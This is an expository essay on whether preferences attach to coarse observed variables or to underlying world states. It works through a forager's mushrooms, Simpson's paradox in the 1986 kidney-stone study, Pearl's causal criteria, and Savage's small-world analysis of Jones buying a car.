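# Type-level and token-level preferences: should utilities attach to observed variables or to underlying world states?

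## What the question is

Decision theory studies how the beliefs and desires of an agent, meaning anything that can deliberate and act, bear on its choices. It starts from preferences, where an agent wants one outcome more than another. The agent compares outcomes under descriptions, and most descriptions are rough. "I eat a brown mushroom" fits many different meals. Someone may rank outcomes under a description like that for years and then learn that it groups together things that differ in ways she cares about, or might come to care about. She then has an old preference and a more detailed picture of the world, and it is not obvious how that preference should apply to the new picture.

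How she should treat the old preference depends partly on what preferences are about. If utilities attach to the coarse variables that an agent observes and names, the old preference counts in its own right. If they attach to the underlying states of the world, it was only ever a rough summary of how she values those states.

The terms "type" and "token" come from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose" contains three word types and ten word tokens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens*, a type is a general sort of thing, and its tokens are the particular concrete instances. A type is more than the collection of its tokens. If one person had never been born, the set of human beings would be different, but the species would be the same. Similarly, "brown mushroom" remains the same kind even though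 a new crop comes up each autumn.

In this report, a type-level preference is between kinds of outcome, and a token-level preference is between particular states or occurrences, described as finely as the agent's world model allows. The world model is the agent's account of which states are possible and how they produce what it observes. Neither "type-level preference" nor "token-level preference" is a standard term in decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) classifies preferences in other ways, such as by whether the alternatives are mutually exclusive.

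A coarse variable is a description that groups several finer states under one value. For example, "what I eat tonight" is a coarse variable whose values include "a brown mushroom" and "bread". The states grouped under a value are its fine states, and refinement means replacing a coarse description with two or more finer ones that divide it. The terms "type" and "token" are borrowed loosely from Peirce, because a fine state is usually still a sort of thing (a mushroom of this species, eaten fresh) rather than a single instance, and an agent who learns more may divide it again.

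An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants it, and decision theorists determine it by asking about gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not, so averaging utilities makes sense. Averaging numbers that only rank outcomes does not, because relabelling them can change which average is higher even if the ranking stays the same. For example, an even chance of 2 or 4 has a higher average than an even chance of 0 or 5, but a lower one if the 5 is relabelled as 10.

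### Two meanings of "observed variable"

An observed variable can be a coarse feature of the world, such as whether a woman is eating a brown mushroom. It can also be the agent's own sensor readings, such as her seeing a brown patch and tasting a certain taste. When her senses mislead her, the readings don't match the feature. A good enough imitation made of soy protein would give her the same readings as a mushroom, but if she wanted to eat a mushroom, she would not have got what she wanted.

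John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* gives a grimmer example. To learn his preferences, an AI shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one of these worlds, a genocide is quietly under way in an obscure country. Nothing in the pictures reveals it, so he ranks that world about as high as one without a genocide. His ranking of the pictures is sincere, but he would still prefer the world without the genocide, because he cares about the worlds themselves.

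Utility can still be attached to sensor readings, and some have proposed this for artificial agents because the readings stay the same kind of thing when the world model changes. *Values*, an introductory page on the theory of agents, grants that such values are consistent, since every world model must ultimately rest on observations, but calls them a "fairly impoverished type of value structure". People do have some preferences about their own inner states, such as pain, but most preferences are about the world beyond those states. Below, "coarse variable" always means a feature of the world, not a sensor reading.

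### The forager's mushrooms

A forager gives "eat a brown mushroom" a utility of 10 and "eat bread" a utility of 6, so she picks mushrooms. Then she learns that the brown mushrooms in her wood are two species that she cannot tell apart. Nine in ten belong to a species worth 12 to her. The tenth makes her ill, and eating it is worth −8. The average is

0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−8) = 10.8 − 0.8 = 10,

so her old figure was right as an average, and she has no reason yet to change her dinner. After a wet summer the harmful species spreads until the mix is half and half. Now the average is

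0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−8) = 2,

and bread wins. The switch comes when the good species falls to 70 per cent of the crop, where the average is exactly 6. If instead her utility stays fixed to the coarse description, "eat a brown mushroom" is still worth 10 and she goes on picking, whatever grows in the wood.

The calculation is an instance of the averaging equation. Write c for a coarse description, f₁, f₂ and so on for the fine states that divide it, U for utility, and P(fᵢ | c) for the probability of a fine state given that the coarse description is true. Then

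U(c) = P(f₁ | c) × U(f₁) + P(f₂ | c) × U(f₂) + …

Richard Jeffrey based his theory of rational choice, published in 1965, on this formula. In his version, c can be any proposition, meaning anything that can be true or false, and the agent may divide it as she likes. She could divide rain by whether she takes a trip to the beach, or by how many millimetres fall in an hour. The fine states can be divided further too. The 12 for the good species, for example, could be an average over fresh and stale specimens. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Jeffrey's theory as partition invariant, which means that how an agent divides the possibilities never changes how desirable an act is.

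Under the rival principle, the inheritance rule, every fine state takes the utility of the coarse description it falls under, so U(fᵢ) = U(c) for every i. A forager who follows this rule assigns both species a utility of 10.

The two principles also assign different values to learning to tell the species apart. Suppose the mix is still nine to one and the values are 12 and −8. A forager who can recognise the harmful mushroom eats bread instead, so her evenings are worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 6 = 11.4 on average, compared with 10 before. She should therefore be willing to go to some trouble over a field guide, which would be worth nothing to her if both species had a value of 10.

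### Which side of the equation comes first

The averaging equation is consistent with the inheritance rule. If both species are worth 10, the average is 10 in any proportions and the equation holds. Both those who believe that utilities attach to coarse descriptions and those who believe that they attach to fine states can therefore accept the equation. They disagree about which side of it determines the other.

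*Decision Problems*, a book chapter on choice under uncertainty, describes a commuter who values a bus ride at 3 in light traffic and 0 in heavy traffic. The commuter thinks the two equally likely, so the bus has an expected value of 1.5 and beats walking, which is worth 1. It seems clear here that the 1.5 is derived from the 3 and the 0. On the token-level view, the forager's 10 was also an expected value, though she did not know what it averaged. On the type-level view, she assigned the 10 directly, and any values for the two species have to be derived from it.

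The algebra alone does not favour either view. The fine utilities and the probabilities determine the coarse utility. One coarse utility is not enough to determine the fine ones, since at nine to one, 12 and −8 average 10, but so do 11 and 1, or 10 and 10. Two coarse utilities for different mixes are enough. An agent who values mushrooms at 10 when the mix is nine to one, and at 2 when it is even, must by the equation value the species at 12 and −8. An agent who answers 10 both times must value both species at 10. Since the computation can run in either direction, its direction is poor evidence about which attitude an agent had first. A reader commenting on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay that compares two formal frameworks for choice, makes the general point that theorems deriving utilities from preferences, or the reverse, show that one can represent the other but not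 which is more basic.

The equation does rule out a coarse utility outside the range of the fine ones. For example, she cannot coherently value eating a brown mushroom at 15 while valuing no species of brown mushroom above 12.

### The chess player's pieces

In some cases, unlike the poisoning case, the inheritance rule seems sensible. Suppose a woman playing chess wants to win. She has always thought the club's sets were boxwood, but now learns that half of them are plastic. "I win" turns out to cover two finer states, winning with wood and winning with plastic, and her utility for winning passes unchanged to both. If the club replaces every wooden set with a plastic one next year, she will want to win just as much.

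Leonard Savage's theory, the best-known account of choice under uncertainty, requires outcomes to be specific in every way that matters to their value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "I drink lemonade this weekend" fails this requirement, because lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one. "I win" meets it, at least with respect to whether the pieces are wooden or plastic. *Toy model piece #4*, an essay on how to model human preferences, tries a related idea. Its author considers the idea a failed attempt at a general definition, but it separates the present cases rather well. It divides a description of the world into a foreground and a background. Preferring one foreground to another means finding it better against any given background, when both have the same background. Winning is better than losing with wooden pieces and also with plastic ones. Mushrooms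 are not better than bread against every background, because where only the harmful species grows, mushrooms have a value of −8 and bread has a value of 6.

The obvious explanation of the difference is that the two women want their coarse outcomes for different reasons. The chess player has a final preference, which means she wants her outcome for its own sake. The forager has a derived preference, because she wants the mushroom for what she believes it will give her, a good supper and no stomach ache. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for the same distinction. One of its examples is a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well drop the preference. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold that a consistent preference can be criticized as irrational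 only when it is derived, and the fault then seems to lie in a false belief.

This suggests that agents should recompute their derived preferences and keep their final ones, which answers only part of the question. First, an agent's choices may not show whether a coarse preference is derived or final. Another forager might eat brown mushrooms every autumn because her grandmother did, want the mushroom as such, and accept the occasional bad night. Until the discovery, her choices could match the first forager's exactly. An agent may be unsure which of the two she is, especially if, on one view, preferences are summaries of past experiences. Second, new information can make it unclear what a final preference covers. Suppose the chess player, who wanted to win for its own sake, learns that in half of her wins the opponent let her win. Those games were wins by the rules, but it is far from clear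 that they were wins in the sense she wanted.

### Keep, recompute or form anew

An agent in this position can keep the old preference by giving each fine state the utility of the coarse state it belongs to. This fits the chess player and her plastic pieces. A more general argument for it is that the agent ranked a kind of outcome, and learning more about the instances does not change the kind. The forager example shows that keeping the old preference can also have bad consequences.

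The forager can instead recompute the utility of eating the mushroom from the fine states. In Jeffrey's 1977 model of this, an agent has a fixed utility for each possible world (a complete way things could be), and learning changes only the probabilities. When she comes to accept a proposition A, her new utility for X is her old utility for X and A together. If the forager learns that the mushroom in her hand is of the harmful species, the utility of eating it drops from 10 to −8, which is the utility she already assigned to eating a harmful mushroom. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in the same year that many apparent changes of preference, including addiction and fashion, are really changes in information, particularly about prices and incomes, and that the underlying preferences stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether such models can cover every case,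 because they work only under fairly strong constraints.

Recomputing requires utilities for the fine states, so Jeffrey's model needs possible worlds that already differ by species and already have values. This is believable for the forager, who disliked being ill long before she heard of a second species. It is harder to believe for an agent whose world model could not represent the distinction. *Values* warns that some changes to a world model may leave the old value function meaningless, with no sensible way to carry it over.

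In such a case the agent may have to form a new preference. An incomplete set of preferences can have exactly one completion, which observation or introspection would reveal, or several, with nothing yet to decide between them. Recomputing assumes that there is exactly one. An agent who forms a new preference is filling a real gap, and the new preference may unsettle her others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man choosing between mustards. He prefers brand A to B and B to C, then tires of A and comes to like C better than A. His new ranking could be C, A, B or C, B, A, because preferring C to A does not settle where B belongs.

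## Kidney stones: a preference that reverses when a hidden variable is found

The forager's numbers were invented, but a similar problem arises in real data from a 1980s medical study. The difference is that here a new distinction reverses a preference although nothing in the world has changed.

Charig, Webb and colleagues (*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, 1986) compared treatments for kidney stones in 1,052 patients. They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones had gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78 per cent). Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which a surgeon removes the stone through a puncture in the patient's back, succeeded in 289 of 350 (83 per cent). They estimated that it also cost the health service about half as much.

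Suppose a patient with a kidney stone cares only about recovering. If recovery has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, a treatment's expected utility is its chance of success. Going by these figures, she prefers the percutaneous method, at 0.83, to surgery, at 0.78.

Each of those numbers covers patients with small stones and patients with large ones. Julious and Mullee (1994), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, returned to the study as an example of how such a figure can mislead, and *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) works through the split by stone size:

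| | Open surgery | Percutaneous method |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better with small stones and with large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson.

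It comes from who received which treatment. Small stones are easier to treat, and 77 per cent of the percutaneous patients had them, compared with 25 per cent of the surgical patients. Each overall rate is an average of the two rates above it, weighted by that treatment's own mix of stones:

Open surgery: 0.249 × 0.931 + 0.751 × 0.730 = 0.780

Percutaneous: 0.771 × 0.867 + 0.229 × 0.688 = 0.826

To compare the treatments fairly, give them the same mix. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones, which is 51 per cent:

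Open surgery: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833

Percutaneous: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779

*Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) gets nearly the same result from rounded rates, 0.832 for open surgery and 0.782 for the percutaneous method. This is almost exactly the reverse of the overall success rates. According to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), doctors knew the size of the stones and gave the less invasive treatment to the milder cases, which made it look more effective than it was. A hospital that relied on the overall rates and moved every patient to the percutaneous method would expect a success rate of 83 per cent and get about 78.

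The sample is too small to prove that surgery was better. For large stones, surgery's success rate is about four percentage points higher, but the standard error of that difference is nearly six points. The discussion below treats the rates as exact because the question is what a patient should prefer if she believes them.

### Which weights to use

The averaging equation also holds for the old figures if the patient takes the proportions in the study as her probabilities. Her preference must therefore have reversed because the weights changed, not just because the treatments were divided by stone size. The study's proportions of small stones reflect how doctors assigned patients, and choosing surgery does not make a patient's stone large. She should use the same probability that her stone is small for both treatments, whatever she thinks that probability is.

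She does not even need to know that number. If w is the probability that her stone is small, the advantage of surgery is

w × 0.064 + (1 − w) × 0.043,

which is positive for every w from 0 to 1. This is a case of what Savage called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Democrats were going to win the election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Republicans were. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win.

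In *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016), the computer scientist Judea Pearl traces how philosophers found the restriction that the principle needs. Jeffrey changed the election to one for mayor and supposed that buying the property would help the Democrat, whom the businessman expects to ruin the city. Buying is a good deal once either candidate has won, but a terrible one beforehand. Jeffrey concluded that the principle applies only where the states are independent of the acts. Pearl thinks this condition excludes too much, since stone size and treatment were clearly not independent in the hospital's records. He requires only that the act not *cause* a change in the probabilities of the states. Surgery meets this requirement because it has no effect on how large the stone was when the patient arrived.

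Jeffrey's equation can still give the patient the right answer. It uses her own probabilities, and if she thinks her choice has no bearing on the size of her stone, each size gets the same weight under both treatments and surgery has the higher expected utility. Pearl objects that probabilities alone cannot express the difference between choosing an act and finding out that someone has done it. That difference matters if, for example, large stones hurt more and pain makes people more likely to choose surgery, because her own inclination to choose it is then evidence that her stone is large. Even so, she can usually take the pain into account before she decides.

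For some choices, the overall figures are the right ones to use. Pearl describes a betting game, devised by the mathematician Colin Blyth, that can be played with these records. A gambler chooses surgery or the percutaneous treatment, draws files at random until she finds a patient who had it, and bets a dollar that it succeeded. She should choose the percutaneous treatment, which had an overall success rate of 83 per cent, even though surgery did better with both sizes of stone. Her choice determines whose file she bets on, so it changes the chance that the stone was small.

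### When a finer description misleads

Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, shows why an agent should not always divide her outcomes as finely as she can and then recompute. Keep every number in the table, but suppose that researchers assigned the treatments at random and that the rows stand for low and high blood pressure *after* treatment. Surgery still has the better rate in each row. But now the percutaneous method gives 77 per cent of its patients low blood pressure, while surgery does so for only 25 per cent, and patients with low blood pressure recover more often. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure therefore leaves out one of the ways the percutaneous method helps them. The overall figures are correct here, so the patient should keep her old preference.

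So identical counts can support opposite choices. A patient should split the counts by a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome, as stone size does, but not by an effect of the treatment. In *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, a letter replying to Julious and Mullee, Charig (1995) quotes their definition of confounding, which requires only that a third variable be strongly associated with the exposure and the outcome. Blood pressure in the altered example would satisfy that definition, so association alone is not enough to decide whether to split by a variable.

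Splitting by a variable can mislead even when the variable comes before the treatment. Suppose that people come to hospital by ambulance if they are rich or very ill, that rich patients choose surgery more often, and that very ill patients recover less often. Even if wealth and illness are unrelated in the population, every ambulance patient who is not rich is very ill. The surgical patients in that group are therefore healthier on average, and surgery looks better than it is. Splitting by ambulance arrival creates this bias, which the overall figures did not have. Pearl's general test is to draw the causal relations as arrows and to split by a variable only if it is not an effect of the treatment and it blocks every misleading path between treatment and outcome.

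The arrows in a causal diagram have to come from knowledge of the case. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) sets out several causal diagrams for the kidney data and picks the one in which stone size affects both treatment and recovery, because doctors considered size when deciding whom to send to surgery. Splitting the data by another variable can also reverse the result of an earlier split. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get better grades than nonsmokers overall, worse grades than nonsmokers of the same age, and better grades than nonsmokers of the same age and family income. An agent who revised her preferences at every split, without asking how the new variable is causally related to the others, would have no reason to trust the last revision more than the first.

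Some preferences cannot be reversed by a given way of grouping the cases. A treatment's overall success rate must lie between its rates for the groups, so a reversal is possible only if the two treatments' ranges overlap. They overlap here, since surgery's rates run from 73 to 93 per cent and the percutaneous method's from 69 to 87. If surgery's lower rate had been above 87 per cent, no mix of stones could have made surgery look worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) cites simulations in which reversals occurred in at most about 3 per cent of cases, though it expresses doubt about how far this result applies to real data, which researchers can divide in many ways.

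### Why recovery keeps its value

The patient cares only about recovery, and she preferred the percutaneous method because she thought it gave her the better chance. If she still prefers it after seeing the recovery rates split by stone size, she prefers the treatment she now believes is less likely to work. The inheritance rule would require this, because it assigns 0.83 to the percutaneous method and 0.78 to surgery for either size of stone. The correct values are 0.87 for the percutaneous method and 0.93 for surgery with small stones, and 0.69 and 0.73 with large ones, so the rule ranks the treatments wrongly for both sizes.

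The table does not show how good it is to recover. Without her preference for recovery, she would have no reason to favour 93 per cent over 87. An agent who recomputes a derived preference has to hold some other preference fixed, and here that is the preference for recovery.

A real patient may also dislike open surgery for its own sake. Suppose she would accept a success rate five percentage points lower to avoid it. Surgery's success rate is 6.4 points higher for small stones and 4.3 points higher for large ones, so she should choose surgery if her stone is small and the percutaneous method if it is large. The discovery still changes her choice, but not how much she dislikes surgery.

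### Utility as a variable in the model

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives a formal account of an agent who is unsure what causes what. Its causal models consist of variables and equations, and each equation determines one variable's value from the values of others. Utility, written UTIL, is a variable with its own equation. The agent assigns probabilities to causal models. She acts by setting a variable directly, which overrides its usual equation, and then observes some of the results. In the kidney patient's case, this gives equal weights because setting the treatment doesn't change the stone.

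After each observation, the agent discards every model that could not have produced it and adjusts the probabilities of the rest. Sometimes this eliminates every model to which she had given any probability. Halpern and colleagues therefore give her reserve beliefs for every possible body of evidence, including evidence she had given zero probability. She does not plan for such surprises, but when one occurs, she switches to the reserve beliefs and chooses again.

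Their example is a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty, which costs money but gets rid of the snakes, and −2 without it. The locals start breeding cobras to collect the money, many escape, and he ends up with −5. His model left out snake breeding and cannot explain the result, so he adopts one that includes it and withdraws the bounty. He does not need to change how much he minds a snake or a payment, because his preference for the bounty was derived in part from his beliefs about its effects, and those beliefs have changed.

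Halpern and colleagues think it "perhaps reasonable" to assume that the agent always observes her own utility, though their framework does not require it. If she does, her utility is also evidence. The governor could tell from the −5 that his model was wrong, even if nobody had counted the snakes. But this evidence corrects only errors that lead to wrong predictions. In another of their examples, a tribe prays before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe gets the utility it expected each day, so it keeps both the belief and the preference for praying derived from it.

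Even wrong predictions may not be enough. Another agent chooses repeatedly between two options and sees a payoff of 1 or 0 each time. She is sure that one option pays off 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but she doesn't know which is which. In fact both pay off half the time. Whichever she tries for long enough starts to look like the worse one, so she keeps switching forever. She observes her utility accurately, but she never considers the true model, and any single result is possible under the models she does consider.

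An agent of this kind never has reason to revise her preference for more UTIL, because everything she learns is about what produces it. This makes utility look like a coarse variable that has value in its own right, with all other preferences derived from it. But this follows from the assumption that the possible values of UTIL are fixed at the start. Halpern and colleagues do not consider an agent who finds that one value covers two states she would rank differently. The assumption that the agent observes her utility also suits some goods better than others. For example, a patient can feel whether she is in pain but needs a scan to detect a stone fragment that causes no symptoms.

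One part of the framework does attach a utility to a description that the agent cannot break down into specific outcomes. Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent who suspects that her models leave something out. She assigns a number, v*, to learning something she cannot foresee, and weights it by the chance that an act will surprise her. She does not know what the possible surprises are, so she cannot calculate v* by averaging over them and can only guess a value for the whole group.

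### When the goal itself divides

"Success" in the 1986 study was a coarse variable too. It grouped patients whose stones had gone with patients who still had a fragment of less than 2 mm, and it didn't distinguish between the ways they reached that result. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Percutaneous nephrolithotomy versus open surgery for surgical treatment of patients*, combined later studies of large, branching stones called staghorn stones. They found no significant difference between the two methods in the proportion of patients eventually free of stones. The percutaneous method caused fewer complications, but open surgery more often cleared the stones immediately.

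If the patient wants success only because it will spare her pain, she can treat these distinctions as she treated stone size. She finds out how often a fragment causes trouble later and adjusts the value she places on "success" to match. Her preference for success is then also derived, while her preference for freedom from pain stays fixed.

At some point, though, she reaches something she wants for its own sake, and she may then face the same doubt as the chess player whose opponents let her win. Suppose she wants to be healthy, and learns that a fragment will stay in her kidney for life but never harm her. She can't use a success rate to decide whether that counts as healthy, because she must decide what counts as success before a success rate is useful.

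## Buying a car: Savage's small worlds

The kidney patient could not use a success rate until she had decided what counted as success. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) sets out a theory of choice in which the agent settles all such questions at the start, so she has a list of possible outcomes, each with a fixed value. Savage knew that real agents have no such list, and he examined what happens when they reason as if they did.

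In Savage's theory, a state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. If the cook breaks it straight into the bowl, the consequence is a six-egg omelet in the state where the egg is good and no omelet in the state where it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first guarantees an omelet but leaves a saucer to wash.

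The cook might not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet. Breaking the egg into the bowl then has no definite consequence in the rotten state. Savage therefore divides each state in two, according to whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Each act now has a definite consequence in each of the four states. He treats uncertainty about a consequence as a sign that the states are too coarse.

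*A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) describes the main result of Savage's theory. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain postulates, those preferences determine a probability for every set of states and a utility for every consequence, and she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. An observer who knew only her choices could therefore work out what she believes and what she wants. But Savage found that when the outcomes are coarse, the observer can be wrong about her beliefs.

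### Owning a car as an uncertain act

Savage's buyer, Jones, can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. Savage points out that none of these three goods is certain, though the simplest analysis treats them as if they were. The convertible is more fragile, and Jones will be compensated for that only if he gets the long holiday he hopes to spend somewhere warm and scenic. He would regret buying either car if illness in the family left him short of money, and he would be glad to own one if prices rose sharply.

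"Jones owns the convertible" is a consequence in what Savage calls a small world, a simplified description that ignores some distinctions between states. In the grand world, which includes every distinction that matters to Jones, owning the convertible is an act whose consequences depend on holidays, illness and inflation.

Suppose that the convertible is worth 3 to Jones if he gets his holiday and 1 if he does not, and that he thinks the two equally likely. Its utility is then an average over the finer states, as in the forager's case:

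0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

If the sedan is worth 1.8 with or without a holiday, he buys the convertible. Like the forager, he would switch if the better state became unlikely enough, in this case less than 40 per cent likely.

Savage notes that a prize is often an opportunity to choose among several acts, most obviously when it is cash. He suggests letting the best of these acts stand for the prize, and in his theory an act can be a whole plan. If Jones could sell the convertible for money worth 1.5 to him as soon as he learned there would be no holiday, his best plan would be to sell it in that case and keep it otherwise. Owning it would then be worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

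Savage's ideal agent would make only one decision in his life, how to live, after considering every possible plan in every possible state. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" as practical advice, since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. People have to cut their decisions down to small worlds. Savage could not give general rules for choosing a small world, and he thought the choice might always be a matter of judgement and experience.

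### How a small world can mislead

Savage next offers Jones lottery tickets with cars and cash as prizes. A simpler lottery, with only the convertible or nothing as prizes, is enough to show the problem. Winning nothing is worth 0 to Jones in every state. With one ticket, Jones wins the convertible if he gets his holiday, and with another, he wins it if he does not.

An analyst wants to learn from Jones's choices how likely he thinks the holiday is. She knows that owning the convertible is worth 2 to him, so she gives it a fixed utility of 2. He values the first ticket at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. She sets the probability of a holiday times 2 equal to 1.5 and concludes that he considers a holiday 75 per cent likely, when he actually considers it 50 per cent likely.

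Her mistake was to follow the inheritance rule. Because "Jones owns the convertible" was worth 2, she assumed that owning it was worth 2 with a holiday and 2 without. Her figure was right as an average, but it left out the difference in value between the two states, so her probability absorbed that difference.

She cannot discover the mistake from any choice Jones makes in this small world. The table adds a third prize, a half share in the convertible. In either state it is worth half as much to him as the whole car, so she gives it a utility of 1.

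| With a holiday / without one | Jones's own valuation | The analyst's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible / convertible | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2 |
| Convertible / nothing | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5 |
| Nothing / convertible | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 |
| Half share / convertible | 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 |

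The two columns agree because a state affects the value of a ticket only through the product of its probability and the value of the prize in that state. A probability of 0.5 and a value of 3 give the same product as 0.75 and 2. The analyst can infer these products from Jones's choices, but she can split them into probabilities and values in more than one way. Her probabilities add up to 1, as they should. Jones is coherent and appears so in her account, which predicts every choice he makes among these prizes.

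The error matters once she uses the probability for something else. Suppose Jones asks her about a cash bet that gains him 1 unit of utility if he gets his holiday, and money is worth the same to him either way. She tells him the bet is worth 0.75. If it costs 0.6 and he follows her advice, he pays more than the 0.5 it is worth by his own beliefs.

Savage gives a general formula for the probability that an analyst would infer. For an event B and two prizes, it is

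inferred probability of B = P(B) × (average gap in value between the prizes if B is true) ÷ (average gap overall)

In Jones's case this is 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Savage calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if the agent's preferences in it satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and a microcosm if it also gives the right probabilities and utilities. He was somewhat surprised to find that the utilities of a pseudo-microcosm are always right, so only its probabilities can be wrong.

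Strictly, two states are too few for Savage's postulates, which require infinitely many. His example uses the points of a square with sides of length 1, all equally likely, and a small world that records only how far across the square a point lies. He does not specify how the prize's value varies, but if it rises in proportion to the point's distance from the left edge, the formula gives the right half of the square a probability of 0.75, although that half covers only half the area.

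### When to trust a small world

A small world gives the right probabilities if no event in it changes the average gap in value between two prizes. In symbols, for any prizes f and g and any event B in the small world that has some chance of happening,

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g),

where E is the average over the finer states. Jones's lottery fails this condition, because the convertible beats nothing by 3 with a holiday and by 1 without one. An ordinary lottery with numbered tickets in a drum passes. As Savage observes, the value of a car to someone does not normally depend on which number comes up, except through the rules of the lottery.

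Checking the condition in general is harder, because the averages are taken over the states of the grand world, which Savage says he introduced "tongue in cheek". He hoped to avoid this check by finding two prizes, one worth more than the other, whose values are the same in every state. If the agent's preferences satisfy the postulates, one such pair guarantees that the probabilities are right. But this requires knowing that the prizes' values are constant, and a conversation with Francesco Brambilla persuaded Savage that this also means taking the grand world seriously.

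Some failures show up as violations of the postulates. One postulate requires that an agent who prefers one prize to another also prefers it given any event. If the sedan is added to the list of prizes, Jones violates this postulate, because he prefers the convertible with a holiday (3 against 1.8) and the sedan without one (1.8 against 1). Under another postulate, the event he would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. Jones violates this too, because he would rather bet on the holiday when the prize is the convertible, but doesn't mind which way he bets when it is the sedan.

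So the analyst's error goes unnoticed only if the gaps between all the prizes grow or shrink by the same factor from one state to another. Savage thought this was unlikely to happen, though he admitted that he could not define a usable test for it. His confidence seems too high. Bets with two prizes are a natural way to measure how likely someone thinks an event is, but with only two prizes, the requirement that bets should not depend on the prize is always met. Some events also affect the worth of nearly everything. Suppose that Jones thinks he has an even chance of falling ill, and that any prize would improve his life half as much if he were ill. Using the formula, the analyst would infer from his bets that he gives illness a probability of 1/3, which makes him look more confident about his health than he is. Adding more prizes would not reveal the error if illness halved the value of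 each.

### Building the state into the prize

Decision theorists call a utility state-dependent when the value of a consequence varies with the state in which the agent receives it. Savage's theory excludes such utilities, and the usual remedy is to describe the consequence in more detail. Jones's "convertible" becomes two consequences with constant values: "convertible with a holiday", worth 3, and "convertible without a holiday", worth 1.

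This remedy creates another difficulty. In Savage's framework, any way of assigning consequences to states counts as an act, and the agent must have preferences among all of them. One of these acts gives Jones both the convertible and a holiday in every state, including the state where he gets no holiday. It is hard to say what he would be choosing, let alone how much he would pay for it.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, objects to such constant acts and to similar devices in other theories. He argues that these theories can derive unique probabilities from an agent's preferences only by assuming far too many options. To compare an agent's confidence in two events, they need equally good outcomes, one in each event. If the events are a long holiday and a serious illness, this would require something good enough to make up for the illness, or bad enough to spoil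 the holiday to the same degree, but often there is no plausible candidate.

Joyce treats an agent's confidence as a separate attitude with its own rules, instead of deriving it from preferences alone. He points out that a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely. The analyst could then ask Jones whether he thinks a holiday more likely than not, and his answer would rule out a probability of 0.75. With the probability fixed at 0.5, his valuations of the two tickets give the convertible a value of 3 with a holiday and 1 without. This requires evidence of Jones's beliefs other than his bets, such as what he says or how he reasons.

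### Shafer's objection and Joyce's reply

So far we have assumed that Jones has definite values for the finer outcomes, even if the analyst cannot see them. Shafer (1986) questions this assumption in *Savage Revisited*. He argues that agents construct their probabilities and preferences, along with the small worlds in which they make those judgements. His objection to Savage is that the values an agent arrives at depend on how finely she describes the problem.

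Suppose someone asks Jones how much he would like the convertible. He pictures himself driving it and says 2.5. Asked how much he would like it with a holiday and without one, he says 3 and 1, which average 2. On Savage's picture, at least one of these answers is a mistake, because the coarse value has to be the average of the fine ones. On Shafer's, Jones may have had no value for the convertible until someone asked, and constructed one in response to each question. The fine answers may be better, since he considered more in giving them, but they don't show what he was evaluating when he gave the coarse answer.

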